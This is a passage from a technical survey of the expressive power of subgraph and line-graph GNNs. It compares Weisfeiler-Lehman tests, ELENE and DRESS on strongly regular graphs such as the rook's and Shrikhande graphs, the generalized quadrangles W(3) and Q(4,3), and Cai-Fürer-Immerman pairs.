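The theorem assumes a 1-WL encoder, so it does not contradict the success of PPGN inside egonets. PPGN multiplies matrices within each subgraph, so it updates the pair (w, x) in the egonet of v by summing over another vertex y. This update involves four vertices (v, w, x and y), but the imitation above can handle only three.

Edge deletion avoids the 3-WL limit for a similar reason. It singles out two vertices, u and v, so the colour of w in that subgraph describes the triple (u, v, w). When 1-WL compares w with a neighbour x, the comparison again involves four vertices, the number needed to recognise a 4-clique.

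| What the policy singles out | Base encoder | What gets a colour | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| a vertex v | 1-WL | pairs (v, w) | 3-WL |
| a vertex v | 3-WL | triples (v, w, x) | 4-WL |
| an edge uv | 1-WL | triples (u, v, w) | 4-WL |

The 4-WL bound in the last two rows follows from the same comparison as before, with the folklore test on triples in place of 2-FWL. With a 3-WL encoder, even vertex deletion separates the 16-vertex pair, because the encoder can count triangles among the vertices that lost an edge.

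Bevilacqua and colleagues prove that DS-GNN with 1-hop egonets and a 3-WL encoder is strictly stronger than 3-WL. The result requires the bag to also contain the original graph, which they allow for every policy. Without it, the method cannot distinguish a 20-cycle from two disjoint 10-cycles, which 3-WL can.

### Levels below the bound

Vertex-based methods with 1-WL encoders differ in how much information their subgraphs exchange, and *A Complete Expressiveness Hierarchy for Subgraph GNNs via Subgraph Weisfeiler-Lehman Tests* sorts them by strength. It proves that marking the root is at least as strong as deleting it or taking its egonet, so only methods that mark the root need to be compared. Each vertex w has a colour c(v, w) in the subgraph of v. Every test updates c(v, w) using its old value and c(v, x) for every neighbour x of w, and stronger tests add one more kind of information.

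| Test | What it adds | Methods at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SWL | nothing | DS-GNN |
| PSWL | c(w, w), the colour of w in its own subgraph | GNN-AK |
| GSWL | c(x, w) for every vertex x | DSS-GNN, GNN-AK with context encoding, SUN |
| SSWL | c(x, w) for every neighbour x of v | ReIGN(2) |

SWL and PSWL each come in two versions, bringing the total to six levels. One version first combines the colours within each subgraph. The other, which is strictly stronger for both tests, first combines the colours that each vertex has across the subgraphs. For the same order of combining, each test in the table is strictly stronger than the one above it.

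Frasca and colleagues introduced SUN and ReIGN(2). ReIGN(2) is a general family of layers with 39 basic operations for marked subgraphs, and SUN is a smaller network chosen from that family. SUN is no stronger than DSS-GNN, although it uses more operations. Only three operations are needed for the full power of ReIGN(2).

None of these methods matches 3-WL, which settles a question Frasca and colleagues had left open. Even SSWL is strictly weaker than a version of 2-FWL that uses only vertices w adjacent or equal to u or v, and that version is strictly weaker than full 2-FWL. None of these tests, including 2-FWL, can distinguish strongly regular graphs with the same parameters.

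### Describing each edge by its shared surroundings

Edge deletion detects whether the common neighbours of two adjacent vertices are adjacent to each other. In *Improving Subgraph-GNNs via Edge-Level Ego-Network Encodings*, Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2023) record this information directly in an encoding called ELENE, which they compute before training and give to a message-passing network.

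The vertex version of ELENE describes the egonet of v by listing four numbers for each vertex w in it: the distance from v to w, the number of edges from w to vertices one step closer to v, the degree of w, and the number of edges from w to vertices one step farther away. In both 16-vertex graphs, the list for every 2-hop egonet contains (0, 0, 6, 6) once, (1, 1, 6, 3) six times and (2, 2, 6, 0) nine times, so the vertex version does not distinguish the two graphs.

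For a general strongly regular graph, the second number for a vertex at distance 2 is μ. The paper mistakenly gives k − μ, but its conclusion that the parameters determine the whole list is still correct.

The edge version looks at the part that the egonets of two adjacent vertices u and v have in common. At radius 1, this part consists of u, v and their λ common neighbours. It contains the edge uv, two edges from each common neighbour to u and v, and any edges between common neighbours, so

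edges in the shared part = 1 + 2λ + the number of 4-cliques that contain uv.

This gives 6 for every edge of the rook's graph and 5 for every edge of the Shrikhande graph. At radius 2, the count can't distinguish the two graphs because both egonets are the whole graph and share all 48 edges.

Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues also built a learned version, ELENE-L, which updates vectors for vertices and edges during training. In a single run on SR25, ELENE-L classified all fifteen graphs correctly with edge information but not without it.

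The update rule in the paper cannot account for this result on its own. The new vector of an edge uv is computed from a sum over the vertices w whose egonets contain both u and v. Each term depends on the current vectors and on the distances and edge counts of u and v within the egonet of w. If all vertices start with the same vector, and all edges do too, these sums are the same for every edge of every graph with the same parameters. The rule for vertices also keeps equal vectors equal, so the vectors never differ. Separating the graphs requires information about edges between common neighbours. The encoding of the shared part contains this information, so the network probably received that encoding as an input.

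### Running 3-WL on the line graph

Running 3-WL on the line graph also replaces vertices with edges. Whitney proved in 1932 that two connected graphs with isomorphic line graphs are themselves isomorphic, except for the triangle and the star with three leaves, which both have a triangle as their line graph. For any other pair of connected graphs, testing whether the line graphs are isomorphic therefore determines whether the original graphs are.

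*Theoretical Insights into Line Graph Transformation on Graph Learning* (Yang and Huang, 2024) showed that the line graph of a strongly regular graph is usually not strongly regular. If every vertex in a graph has k neighbours, two edges that share an endpoint have the k − 2 other edges at that endpoint as common neighbours in the line graph. If the two edges are sides of a triangle, the third side is also a common neighbour. In the line graphs of the 16-vertex pair, where k = 6, adjacent vertices therefore have either 4 or 5 common neighbours, but in a strongly regular graph this number must be the same for all adjacent pairs.

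This argument works for every connected strongly regular graph that contains a triangle and is not complete. Yang and Huang also proved that taking the line graph at most twice is enough for any connected graph except the cycles on three, four and five vertices.

Once the graphs are no longer strongly regular, the proof that 3-WL cannot separate them no longer applies, but this does not prove that 3-WL can. In experiments, 3-WL separated none of the 70 strongly regular pairs in the BREC benchmark before the transformation and all of them after it.

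Yang later gave a reason that applies to every graph. One round of 2-FWL on the line graph counts the 4-cliques of the original graph by finding pairs of disjoint edges that have four common neighbours in the line graph. The rook's graph has 48 such ordered pairs, and the Shrikhande graph has none.

A test that separates new pairs of graphs when run on their line graphs might lose other pairs, and weaker tests do lose some. For example, the cube has eight vertices of degree 3. Another graph has three vertices of degree 4 and six of degree 2, where each of the six is adjacent to two of the three and each pair of the three shares two of the six. Both graphs have 12 edges. An edge between vertices of degrees a and b has a + b − 2 neighbours in the line graph, which is 4 for every edge here. 1-WL therefore cannot separate the line graphs, although the degrees separate the original graphs immediately.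 Yang proves that 1-WL on line graphs is strictly weaker than 1-WL on the original graphs, even among connected graphs without Whitney's exception.

If 3-WL can distinguish two connected graphs, it can also distinguish their line graphs, again with Whitney's exception. It also distinguishes the line graphs of the 16-vertex pair, though not the original graphs, so 3-WL is strictly stronger on line graphs. The theorem extends to disconnected graphs if no component is a single vertex, a triangle or a star with three leaves. Yang wrote computer-checked proofs of both versions in the language Lean.

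The proof reconstructs the pair colours of the original graph from those of the line graph. Let B be the matrix with a row for each vertex and a column for each edge, and a 1 wherever the vertex is an endpoint of the edge. If A(L) is the adjacency matrix of the line graph, then

BᵀB = 2I + A(L),

because an edge shares two endpoints with itself and one with each of its neighbours. The final colours of 2-FWL on the line graph correspond to a set of matrices that is closed under multiplication. With the equation above, Yang uses these matrices to recover the degrees of each edge's endpoints and how the colours are distributed around each endpoint. This gives the colours of equal and adjacent pairs of vertices in the original graph, and an induction on distance gives the rest. The final colours of 1-WL do not correspond to such a set of matrices, so the same reconstruction is not available for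 it.

The line-graph method is incomparable with 4-WL. Two different Steiner triple systems on 13 points (collections of triples in which any two points occur together exactly once) give a pair of graphs that 4-WL separates but 3-WL on the line graphs does not. Yang also gives a pair, constructed from the complete graph on five vertices, that 3-WL on the line graphs separates but 4-WL does not.

### What the edge-based methods cost

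This table compares storage and work per round, up to constant factors, for a graph with n vertices, m edges and k neighbours at every vertex. The numbers are for one of the 16-vertex graphs, which has m = 48 and k = 6.

| Method | Colours stored | Work per round | Separates the 16-vertex pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex deletion with 1-WL | n² = 256 | nm = 768 | no |
| 3-WL on the graph, run as 2-FWL | n² = 256 | n³ = 4,096 | no |
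| Edge deletion with 1-WL | nm = 768 | m² = 2,304 | yes |
| 1-hop egonets with 3-WL | n(k + 1)² = 784 | n(k + 1)³ = 5,488 | yes |
| 3-WL on the line graph | m² = 2,304 | m³ = 110,592 | yes |

Edge deletion separates this pair and takes less work per round than 3-WL, which fails to separate it. On denser graphs, edge deletion takes more work per round than 3-WL. For an SR25 graph, m² is 22,500 for edge deletion, and n³ is 15,625 for 3-WL.

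Bevilacqua and colleagues reduce the computation needed for large bags by training on a random 5%, 20% or 50% of the subgraphs in each pass through the data. For predictions, they draw five samples and take a majority vote, so the answer can depend on chance. Sampling would still separate the 16-vertex pair, because a single edge-deleted subgraph from each graph is enough to tell them apart.

ELENE computes its encodings only once. Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues report that encoding a whole graph takes time of order nm or less, and a message-passing network can then use the encodings with little extra computation per layer.

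The line-graph method is practical only when the graph has few edges per vertex. It takes (m/n)³ times as much work as 3-WL on the original graph, or 216 times as much for an SR25 graph. Yang found that even 4-WL was faster on SR25. The folklore form of 4-WL processes n⁴ = 390,625 combinations per round on an SR25 graph, compared with m³ = 3,375,000 for the line graph. For a molecule with 25 atoms and 27 bonds, m³ is 19,683, about 26% more than the 15,625 combinations for 3-WL on the molecule itself.

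## Two graphs on 40 vertices with identical egonets

Every method that separated the 16-vertex pair could do so by detecting 4-cliques. In two graphs with parameters (40, 12, 2, 4), each vertex lies in four 4-cliques and each edge in one, so detecting 4-cliques does not separate them. All egonets in both graphs are isomorphic. Castrillo Velilla tested a fingerprint called DRESS on 51,718 strongly regular graphs, and these two were the only pair with the same parameters that it failed to separate.

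### The DRESS test

DRESS gives each edge a number that reflects how much the surroundings of its two endpoints overlap. It first adds a loop at every vertex, so that each vertex counts as its own neighbour, and then repeats the update

new d(u, v) = Σ ( d(u, x) + d(x, v) ) / ( ‖u‖ · ‖v‖ ).

The sum runs over the common neighbours x of u and v, which now include u and v if they are adjacent. The norm ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of d(u, x) over all neighbours x of u. The numbers converge to the same limits from any positive starting values, and the sorted list of limits is the fingerprint.

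On a strongly regular graph, every edge gets the same limit, as *DRESS* (2026) notes. The rule always gives a loop the value 2, so the common value d of the edges satisfies

kd² − 2λd − 4 = 0.

For (40, 12, 2, 4), d is about 0.768. DRESS on the whole graph therefore cannot separate strongly regular graphs with the same parameters.

DRESS without deletions is not equivalent to 2-WL under either numbering, although Castrillo Velilla describes it that way. The equation above holds whenever all vertices have degree k and all adjacent pairs share λ neighbours. It gives different values for the 6-cycle (√2) and two triangles (2), which 2-WL in the graph-learning sense cannot distinguish. It also gives the same value, √2, for an 8-cycle and two 4-cycles, which 2-FWL separates.

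To separate strongly regular graphs, Castrillo Velilla deletes each vertex in turn, runs DRESS on the rest and pools all the edge values. Vertex deletion with 1-WL fails on the 16-vertex pair, but this method works because DRESS uses common neighbours. Any two adjacent neighbours of the deleted vertex v have one other common neighbour, which is adjacent to v in the rook's graph but not in the Shrikhande graph.

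The 51,718 graphs belong to 16 families and form 576,107,171 pairs with the same parameters. The two graphs got different fingerprints in all but one pair. In the eleven smaller families, the differences were at least 137 times the tolerance at which the program stops iterating, so they are not rounding errors. The five largest families contain more than 99.9% of the pairs, but Castrillo Velilla measured the differences on only 2,000 random pairs from each. Rounding errors could account for some of the separations among the unmeasured pairs.

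The two graphs that DRESS could not separate are not isomorphic, because their independence numbers are 10 and 7. The independence number is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. Both graphs have 51,840 symmetries, and for any two vertices in the same graph, some symmetry takes one to the other.

### Generalized quadrangles

According to the monograph *Strongly regular graphs* by Brouwer and Van Maldeghem, the two graphs are the point graphs of the only two generalized quadrangles with four points on each line and four lines through each point. Both graphs have parameters (40, 12, 2, 4) and the same group of 51,840 symmetries, but one has independence number 10 and the other has 7.

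A generalized quadrangle consists of points and lines, and any two points lie on at most one common line. Its main axiom is that for every line L and every point p not on L, exactly one point of L shares a line with p. In the point graph, the vertices are the points, and two are adjacent when they lie on a common line. The axiom implies that the three vertices of any triangle in this graph lie on a single line.

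The parameters follow from these rules. A point has three other points on each of its four lines, so k = 12. The only common neighbours of two adjacent points are the other two points on their line, so λ = 2. If u and v are not adjacent, v is adjacent to exactly one point on each of the four lines through u, so μ = 4.

The first quadrangle, W(3), has as its points the non-zero lists of four numbers modulo 3, where a list and its negative count as the same point. There are (81 − 1)/2 = 40 of them. Two points x and y are adjacent when

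x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ + x₃y₄ − x₄y₃ = 0 (modulo 3).

The line through two adjacent points u and v consists of u, v, u + v and u − v.

The second quadrangle, Q(4,3), is the dual of the first, so points and lines swap roles. Its point graph has the 40 lines of W(3) as vertices, and two are adjacent when they intersect. One can also construct it from lists of five numbers modulo 3, again up to sign, that satisfy x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅² = 0. Pun and Wong recall that this kind of quadrangle is isomorphic to its dual only when 3 is replaced by a power of 2, so W(3) and Q(4,3) are not isomorphic.

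An independent set contains at most one point of each line. Each of its points lies on four of the 40 lines, so the set has at most ten points. Q(4,3) has independent sets of this size, but W(3) does not. *On Geometry and Combinatorics of Finite Classical Polar Spaces* (2024) cites a bound by Tallini that limits independent sets in W(q) to q² − q + 1 points for odd q, which is 7 for q = 3.

In *The Strongly Regular (40, 12, 2, 4) Graphs*, Spence (2000) showed by computer search that exactly 28 graphs have these parameters. Each neighbourhood graph has 12 vertices of degree 2, so it is a union of cycles, and only five such unions occur. One is four disjoint triangles, which 23 of the 28 graphs have at some vertex.

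Only the two quadrangle graphs have four disjoint triangles as the neighbourhood of every vertex. In any such graph, each edge lies in exactly one 4-clique, so the 4-cliques can be taken as lines. A vertex v outside a line has at most one neighbour on it, because two adjacent vertices have no common neighbours outside their line. Of the 40 lines, 36 do not contain v. Each of v's 12 neighbours lies on three of these 36 lines, giving 36 neighbour-line pairs, so v has exactly one neighbour on each line. This is the main axiom of a generalized quadrangle, and only two quadrangles of this size satisfy it.

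### Why egonets do not separate them

In both graphs, every egonet consists of a centre joined to four disjoint triangles. It contains 16 triangles, 12 of which include the centre. A method that uses 1-hop egonets therefore gives every vertex of both graphs the same new colour, even if it can distinguish all non-isomorphic egonets. Because the colours are equal, the coloured egonets remain isomorphic in every later round, and the method never distinguishes the two graphs. This applies to Subgraph-1-WL and to GNN-AK with any base encoder.

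The axioms also explain why DRESS failed. Deleting a vertex v leaves 228 edges of three kinds.

| Edge after deleting v | Number of edges | Common neighbours left | DRESS value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both endpoints were adjacent to v | 12 | 1 | 0.61890 |
| One endpoint was adjacent to v | 108 | 2 | 0.80281 |
| Neither endpoint was adjacent to v | 108 | 2 | 0.76479 |

The axioms determine how many edges of each kind meet at a vertex and which kinds connect it to the neighbours it shares with another vertex. The update rule therefore reduces to the same three equations in three unknowns for both graphs. The last column gives their solution, which matches the three values Castrillo Velilla reports for both graphs.

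Castrillo Velilla instead attributes the collision to symmetry. In each graph, a symmetry takes any vertex to any other, so all 40 vertex-deleted subgraphs are isomorphic, and Castrillo Velilla concludes that a second vertex must be deleted. But this symmetry does not make the subgraphs of one graph look like those of the other. The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph also have this symmetry, and DRESS separates them after a single deletion.

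### Deleting an edge

Edge deletion with 1-WL separates the 16-vertex pair but not this one. Let u and v be adjacent, and let a and b be the other two points on their line. After deleting the edge uv, the first two rounds of 1-WL produce four classes. The table shows how many neighbours a vertex in each class has in every class.

| Class | Size | Neighbours among u, v | Neighbours among a, b | Neighbours adjacent to exactly one of u, v | Neighbours adjacent to neither |
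|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | 2 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| a and b | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Adjacent to exactly one of u, v | 18 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Adjacent to neither | 18 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The axioms determine these numbers. In the third row, for example, p is a vertex adjacent to u but not to v. Besides p and u, the line through them contains two points, both adjacent to u only. On each of the other three lines through p, u's only neighbour is p, while v is adjacent to exactly one of the three remaining points. These lines therefore add three vertices adjacent to v only and six adjacent to neither.

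For the last row, take a vertex w adjacent to neither u nor v. It has exactly one neighbour on the line {u, v, a, b}, which must be a or b. The other two points on the line through w and that neighbour are adjacent to neither u nor v. Besides w, each of w's other three lines contains one point adjacent to u, one adjacent to v and one adjacent to neither.

No class splits after this, so 1-WL gives the same result whichever edge is deleted from either graph. DSS-GNN, which lets the subgraphs share information, cannot separate the two graphs either. Across the 240 edge-deleted subgraphs of each graph, every vertex is in the four classes 12, 12, 108 and 108 times respectively, so the shared information is the same at every vertex.

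### Marking two non-adjacent vertices

The graphs differ in how three mutually non-adjacent vertices connect to the rest of the graph. A marked pair of non-adjacent vertices u and v has four common neighbours. Another eight vertices are adjacent to u only and eight to v only, which leaves 40 − 2 − 4 − 16 = 18 vertices adjacent to neither.

Each common neighbour c has two lines that contain neither u nor v. The other six points on these lines are adjacent to neither u nor v, because u and v each have only one neighbour on each line, namely c. Both graphs therefore have 4 · 6 = 24 edges between the common neighbours and the 18 remaining vertices, but they distribute these edges differently.

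| Common neighbours of u and v that the vertex is adjacent to | Vertices in W(3) | Vertices in Q(4,3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

For W(3), the numbers follow from the fact that being adjacent to a given point is one linear equation in four unknowns. If w is u + v or u − v, its equation follows from those of u and v, so w is adjacent to all four common neighbours. For any other w, the three equations are independent and have one solution up to sign, so w is adjacent to exactly one common neighbour. *Ealy's conjecture in odd characteristic* (2025) gives the general result that, in quadrangles of this type, q + 1 points are adjacent to all common neighbours of two non-adjacent points. For q = 3, these four points are u, v, u + v and u − v.

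In Q(4,3), three pairwise non-adjacent points have either zero or two common neighbours, as *On the metric dimension of affine planes, biaffine planes and generalized quadrangles* (2017) states for all odd q. The 24 edges therefore go to 12 vertices, two to each, and the other six vertices get none.

1-WL detects this difference in its second round. The first round separates the four common neighbours from the rest, and the second counts how many of those four each vertex is adjacent to. Deleting u and v instead of marking them works equally well, because the common neighbours are then the only vertices of degree 10.

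This agrees with the experiments. Castrillo Velilla deleted each of the 780 pairs of vertices in turn, ran DRESS on the remaining graphs and got different fingerprints for W(3) and Q(4,3). A direct computation also showed that 4-WL separates them. The folklore form of 4-WL colours triples and counts the vertices adjacent to all three members of a triple in a single round.

Edge deletion also singles out two vertices, but they are always adjacent. Marking two adjacent vertices leads to the four classes in the edge-deletion table, so it also fails to separate the graphs. A method that marks two vertices must include non-adjacent pairs to separate these graphs with 1-WL.

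Marking one vertex is enough to separate the two graphs if the base encoder is 3-WL. With v marked, 2-FWL first identifies the neighbours of v, and in the next round it counts how many of them are adjacent to both w and x. If v, w and x are pairwise non-adjacent, the count is 1 or 4 in W(3) and 0 or 2 in Q(4,3). Deleting v also works with this encoder, because its former neighbours then have lower degree. Each 2-hop egonet is the whole graph, so PPGN on 2-hop egonets with distances from the root can in principle separate the pair. No encoder can do so on 1-hop egonets.

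### The 4-vertex condition

Both quadrangle graphs satisfy the 4-vertex condition, which mathematicians have studied for decades. A graph satisfies this condition if, for every pattern on four vertices with two of them distinguished, the number of copies that place the distinguished vertices at x and y depends only on whether x and y are adjacent. The same definition works for other sizes. *On highly regular strongly regular graphs* (2014) points out that the 2-vertex condition means that all vertices have the same degree, and the 3-vertex condition means that the graph is strongly regular.

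For four vertices, one only has to count the edges among the common neighbours of x and y. Brouwer, Ihringer and Kantor (2021), in *Strongly regular graphs satisfying the 4-vertex condition*, credit this test to Sims. A strongly regular graph passes if the count is the same number α for all adjacent pairs and the same number β for all non-adjacent pairs. These numbers satisfy

k( λ(λ − 1)/2 − α ) = (n − k − 1)β,

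because both sides, multiplied by n/2, count the sets of four vertices with exactly five edges. In the quadrangle graphs, α = 1 and β = 0, since the two common neighbours of adjacent points lie on one line and the four common neighbours of non-adjacent points are pairwise non-adjacent. The rook's graph also has α = 1 and β = 0. The Shrikhande graph has no 4-cliques, so α would be 0 and β would have to be 6/9. It therefore does not satisfy the condition.

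Two graphs that satisfy the condition with the same parameters and the same α agree on every 4-vertex count. Each edge lies in α 4-vertex cliques, and each clique has six edges. There are therefore nkα/12 of these cliques, or 40 in each of the quadrangle graphs. 3-WL can count all other 4-vertex patterns, and the induced counts follow from these numbers.

The quadrangle graphs also agree on the counts of all five-vertex patterns. *On highly regular strongly regular graphs* reduces this check to a few densely connected patterns. In a quadrangle, the five vertices of such a pattern would have to lie on one line, which has only four points, so these counts are zero in both graphs. *Strongly regular graphs with the 7-vertex condition* (Reichard, 2014) proves that every point graph of a generalized quadrangle satisfies the 5-vertex condition.

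The counts differ for the six-vertex pattern K₃,₃, which has two groups of three vertices and an edge between every two vertices from different groups. W(3) contains 720 copies and Q(4,3) contains none, because no three vertices of Q(4,3) have three common neighbours. In W(3), the points u, v, u + v and u − v and their four common neighbours form two groups of four with all edges between them. There are 45 such pairs of groups, and each contains 4 · 4 = 16 copies of K₃,₃. A Graph Substructure Network therefore needs a pattern with at least six vertices to separate W(3) from Q(4,3), and K₃,₃ is enough.

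Both graphs still satisfy the t-vertex condition for every t, because they are rank 3 graphs, in which some symmetry takes any ordered pair of adjacent vertices to any other, and likewise for non-adjacent pairs. The condition only concerns pairs of vertices within one graph, so two graphs can both satisfy it and have different subgraph counts.

Brouwer and colleagues survey the known graphs that satisfy the 4-vertex condition. These graphs include rank 3 graphs, point graphs of generalized quadrangles, and all strongly regular graphs with λ at most 1, since adjacent vertices then have at most one common neighbour and there can be no edge between common neighbours. The smallest examples that are not rank 3 are three graphs with parameters (36, 14, 4, 6), α = 0 and β = 4. They have no 4-cliques and agree on all 4-vertex counts. A. V. Ivanov found the first graph that satisfies the 5-vertex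 condition but is not rank 3. It has parameters (256, 120, 56, 56), α = 784 and β = 672.

Many strongly regular graphs satisfy the 4-vertex condition, and the BREC benchmark includes pairs of them. Brouwer and colleagues prove that there are at least ⌊v^(1/6)⌋! such graphs on at most v vertices, where the brackets mean rounding down. With up to a million vertices, this gives at least 10! = 3,628,800 graphs. They construct these with a switching operation that changes some edges in graphs related to W(3) but keeps the spectrum and the 4-vertex condition.

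## Long cycles and Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs: differences that egonets miss

The two quadrangle graphs have identical egonets, and 3-WL cannot separate them either. A 12-cycle and two disjoint 6-cycles also have identical egonets, but 3-WL separates them in two rounds. An egonet method and 3-WL can therefore each separate graphs that the other cannot.

### A 12-cycle and two 6-cycles

Each of the 24 egonets in these graphs is a three-vertex path rooted at its middle vertex. Egonet tests therefore fail to distinguish the graphs in any round, whatever the base encoder, as with the quadrangle graphs.

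3-WL separates the two graphs because it can compute distances. In the first round, 2-FWL splits the non-adjacent pairs into those with a common neighbour, which are at distance 2, and those without. Each graph has 24 ordered pairs at distance 2, so the outputs are still the same. In the second round, the test counts, for each pair (u, v), the vertices w that are adjacent to u and at distance 2 from v. Opposite vertices of a 6-cycle have two such w, one in each direction around the cycle, while no pair in the 12-cycle has more than one.

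In general, t rounds of 2-FWL determine all distances up to 2ᵗ, because each round can join two shorter paths at an intermediate vertex w. The test therefore separates any cycle from two cycles of half its length. No fixed egonet radius separates all such pairs. In a cycle with at least 2h + 2 vertices, every h-hop egonet is a path on 2h + 1 vertices, so a cycle with 4h + 4 vertices and two cycles with 2h + 2 vertices have identical h-hop egonets. For the 12-cycle and two 6-cycles, radius 2 fails, but radius 3 works because a 3-hop egonet contains the whole 6-cycle.

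Egonets fail here because they leave out the rest of the graph. If a method marks one vertex and keeps the whole graph, even 1-WL separates the pair, since six vertices of the two 6-cycles have no path to the marked vertex. *Rethinking the Expressive Power of GNNs via Graph Biconnectivity* (2023) describes similar failures in other local methods. A test that uses cycles of up to k vertices is no better than 1-WL on graphs whose cycles are all longer than k, and a test that uses the overlap between the egonets of adjacent vertices is no better on graphs without triangles.

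Together with the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, the cycles show that 3-WL is incomparable with 1-hop egonets read by a 3-WL encoder.

| Test | 16-vertex pair | 12-cycle and two 6-cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 3-WL on the whole graph | ties | separates |
| 1-WL on 1-hop egonets | ties | ties |
| 3-WL on 1-hop egonets | separates | ties |
| 3-WL on 1-hop egonets and on the whole graph | separates | separates |

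### What "not less powerful than 3-WL" means

*Improving the Expressiveness of $K$-hop Message-Passing GNNs by Injecting Contextualized Substructure Information* (2024) defines "not less powerful" in the same weak sense as Zhao and colleagues. A method qualifies if it separates some pair of graphs that 3-WL cannot, even if it fails on other pairs that 3-WL separates. Two incomparable tests are therefore each "not less powerful" than the other.

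The same paper states that 3-WL is an upper bound for its method, SEK-GNN. The two statements contradict each other, because a method bounded by 3-WL cannot separate a pair that 3-WL cannot separate. If SEK-GNN does separate the paper's example, the 16-vertex pair, the upper bound is wrong. The paper takes the bound from theorems about message passing between vertices up to K steps apart and about subgraph methods with 1-WL encoders, but those theorems do not cover the information SEK-GNN adds about the structure of small subgraphs.

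In October 2021, Zhao and colleagues stated a theorem that Subgraph-1-WL with a 3-WL encoder is no less powerful than 3-WL "and can discriminate some graphs" on which 3-WL fails. This wording seems to claim two results, that the method separates everything 3-WL separates and that it also separates more. They later replaced "and" with "that is", so "no less powerful" now means only that the method can discriminate some graphs on which 3-WL fails, which is all they prove.

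*Local Fragments, Global Gains* (2023) uses "at least as expressive" for the stronger relation, in which one method separates every pair that the other does. Its Theorem 3 states that k-WL on local subgraphs is more expressive than k-WL on the entire graph, but at most as expressive as (k+1)-WL. In the folklore numbering, the upper bound holds for k = 2 because one extra vertex in each tuple can represent the root. The claim that the local method is more expressive fails for k = 2 if the method uses only 1-hop egonets, and the 12-cycle and two 6-cycles are a counterexample.

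### Adding the whole graph to the bag

When the bag includes the whole graph, DS-GNN with 1-hop egonets and a 3-WL encoder can separate every pair of graphs that 3-WL separates. This is part of Proposition 2 of Bevilacqua and colleagues.

Suppose that 3-WL separates two graphs G and H. DS-GNN combines the encodings of all subgraphs in a bag without recording which one came from the whole graph, but the encodings in the two bags still differ. Every subgraph keeps all n vertices, so an egonet either has fewer edges than the whole graph or is identical to it. The members of G's bag with the most edges are therefore all copies of G, and the same is true for H. Since 3-WL distinguishes graphs with different numbers of edges, the two bags could contain the same encodings only if 3-WL gave G and H the same output, which contradicts the assumption.

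On large sparse graphs, this addition needs far more memory and computation than the egonets. For a graph with a thousand vertices and ten neighbours per vertex, a PPGN-style encoder stores 1,000 · 11² = 121,000 pairs for all the egonets together, but a million for the whole graph. In each layer, it processes about 1.3 million combinations of a pair and a third vertex for the egonets, but a billion for the whole graph.

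### The Cai-Fürer-Immerman construction

Arvind and colleagues say that graphs 2-FWL cannot tell apart are tricky to construct. Some come from rare combinatorial objects, and others from general constructions. Jin-Yi Cai, Martin Fürer and Neil Immerman published the best-known construction in 1992. It turns a connected base graph into two graphs that differ by a single twist. For any k, a suitable base graph gives a pair that k-WL cannot tell apart.

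The construction replaces every vertex of the base graph with a small graph called a gadget. For a vertex with d edges, numbered 1 to d, Yang and Huang give the gadget as follows:

- For each edge i, there is a pair of vertices aᵢ and bᵢ.
- For each set S of edges with an even number of members, there is a middle vertex m(S).
- The vertex m(S) is adjacent to aᵢ if i is in S, and to bᵢ if it is not.

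For three edges, this gives three pairs and four middle vertices, m(∅), m(12), m(13) and m(23). Each edge of the base graph has one pair in the gadget at each end, and the construction connects the two pairs, a to a and b to b. In the second graph, one base edge has a twist, where a connects to b and b to a.

A gadget has a symmetry that swaps a and b in any even number of its pairs and rearranges the middle vertices to match. Swapping a and b in a single pair would turn the even sets into odd ones, which have no middle vertices. Swapping them in two pairs moves a twist from one edge at that gadget to another. Repeating this moves the twist anywhere in the base graph, and two twists that meet on one edge cancel.

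No sequence of swaps removes a single twist. Suppose that some swaps turn the twisted graph into the untwisted one. Every gadget swaps an even number of pairs, so the total is even. Now count the same swaps along the base edges. An edge without a twist needs zero or two, one at each end, but the twisted edge needs exactly one, so the total is odd. The two counts contradict each other. (This assumes that an isomorphism sends every gadget to itself, which one can enforce by giving each gadget and pair its own colour.)

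A more compact version drops the pairs and connects the middle vertices directly. Two middle vertices from neighbouring gadgets are adjacent if the base edge between them is in both of their sets or in neither. On a twisted edge, they are adjacent if it is in exactly one. Small base graphs then give familiar pairs:

- A triangle gives two triangles and a 6-cycle.
- A 6-cycle gives two 6-cycles and a 12-cycle.
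- A 4-clique gives the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph.

We can check the last case by counting 4-cliques. The base graph has four gadgets with four middle vertices each, for 16 vertices in total. A 4-clique needs one vertex from each gadget, and these must agree on all six base edges. Each such choice corresponds to a set of base edges that meets every base vertex an even number of times. There are eight of these sets (the empty set, four triangles and three 4-cycles), one for each 4-clique of the rook's graph. With a twist, the parity argument rules out every choice, so the Shrikhande graph has no 4-cliques.

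### Why stronger tests need larger base graphs

The k-FWL test compares k + 1 vertices at a time, the k in the tuple and one new vertex w. We can think of it as fixing up to k + 1 gadgets at once and releasing one before it fixes another. The test can detect a twist between two fixed gadgets, but if one of the gadgets next to the twist is not fixed, swaps can move the twist away through that gadget. The test succeeds only if it can confine the twist to smaller and smaller parts of the base graph until no part is left that could contain it.

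Two fixed gadgets cut a cycle into two arcs, and a third can halve the arc that contains the twist. Three gadgets are enough, so 2-FWL separates the 12-cycle from two 6-cycles. On a 4-clique, the twist can still move among the three edges of the fourth gadget when the other three are fixed. The test has to fix all four, so separating the 16-vertex pair takes 3-FWL (4-WL in the graph-learning numbering).

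In general, k + 1 gadgets are enough exactly when the base graph has treewidth at most k, and the bags of a tree decomposition then give the gadgets to fix. Therefore k-WL, in the graph-learning numbering, cannot distinguish the two graphs when k is at most the treewidth. A clique on r vertices has treewidth r − 1, so each added vertex raises the required k by one.

In *DRESS and the WL Hierarchy*, Castrillo Velilla (2026) ran DRESS on such pairs after deleting each set of zero, one, two or three vertices. The table converts the paper's folklore WL numbering to the numbering used in graph learning.

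| Base graph | Vertices in each graph | Weakest WL test that separates the pair | Vertices DRESS had to delete at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-clique | 6 | 3-WL | 0 |
| 4-clique | 16 | 4-WL | 1 |
| 5-clique | 40 | 5-WL | 2 |
| 6-clique | 96 | 6-WL | 3 |
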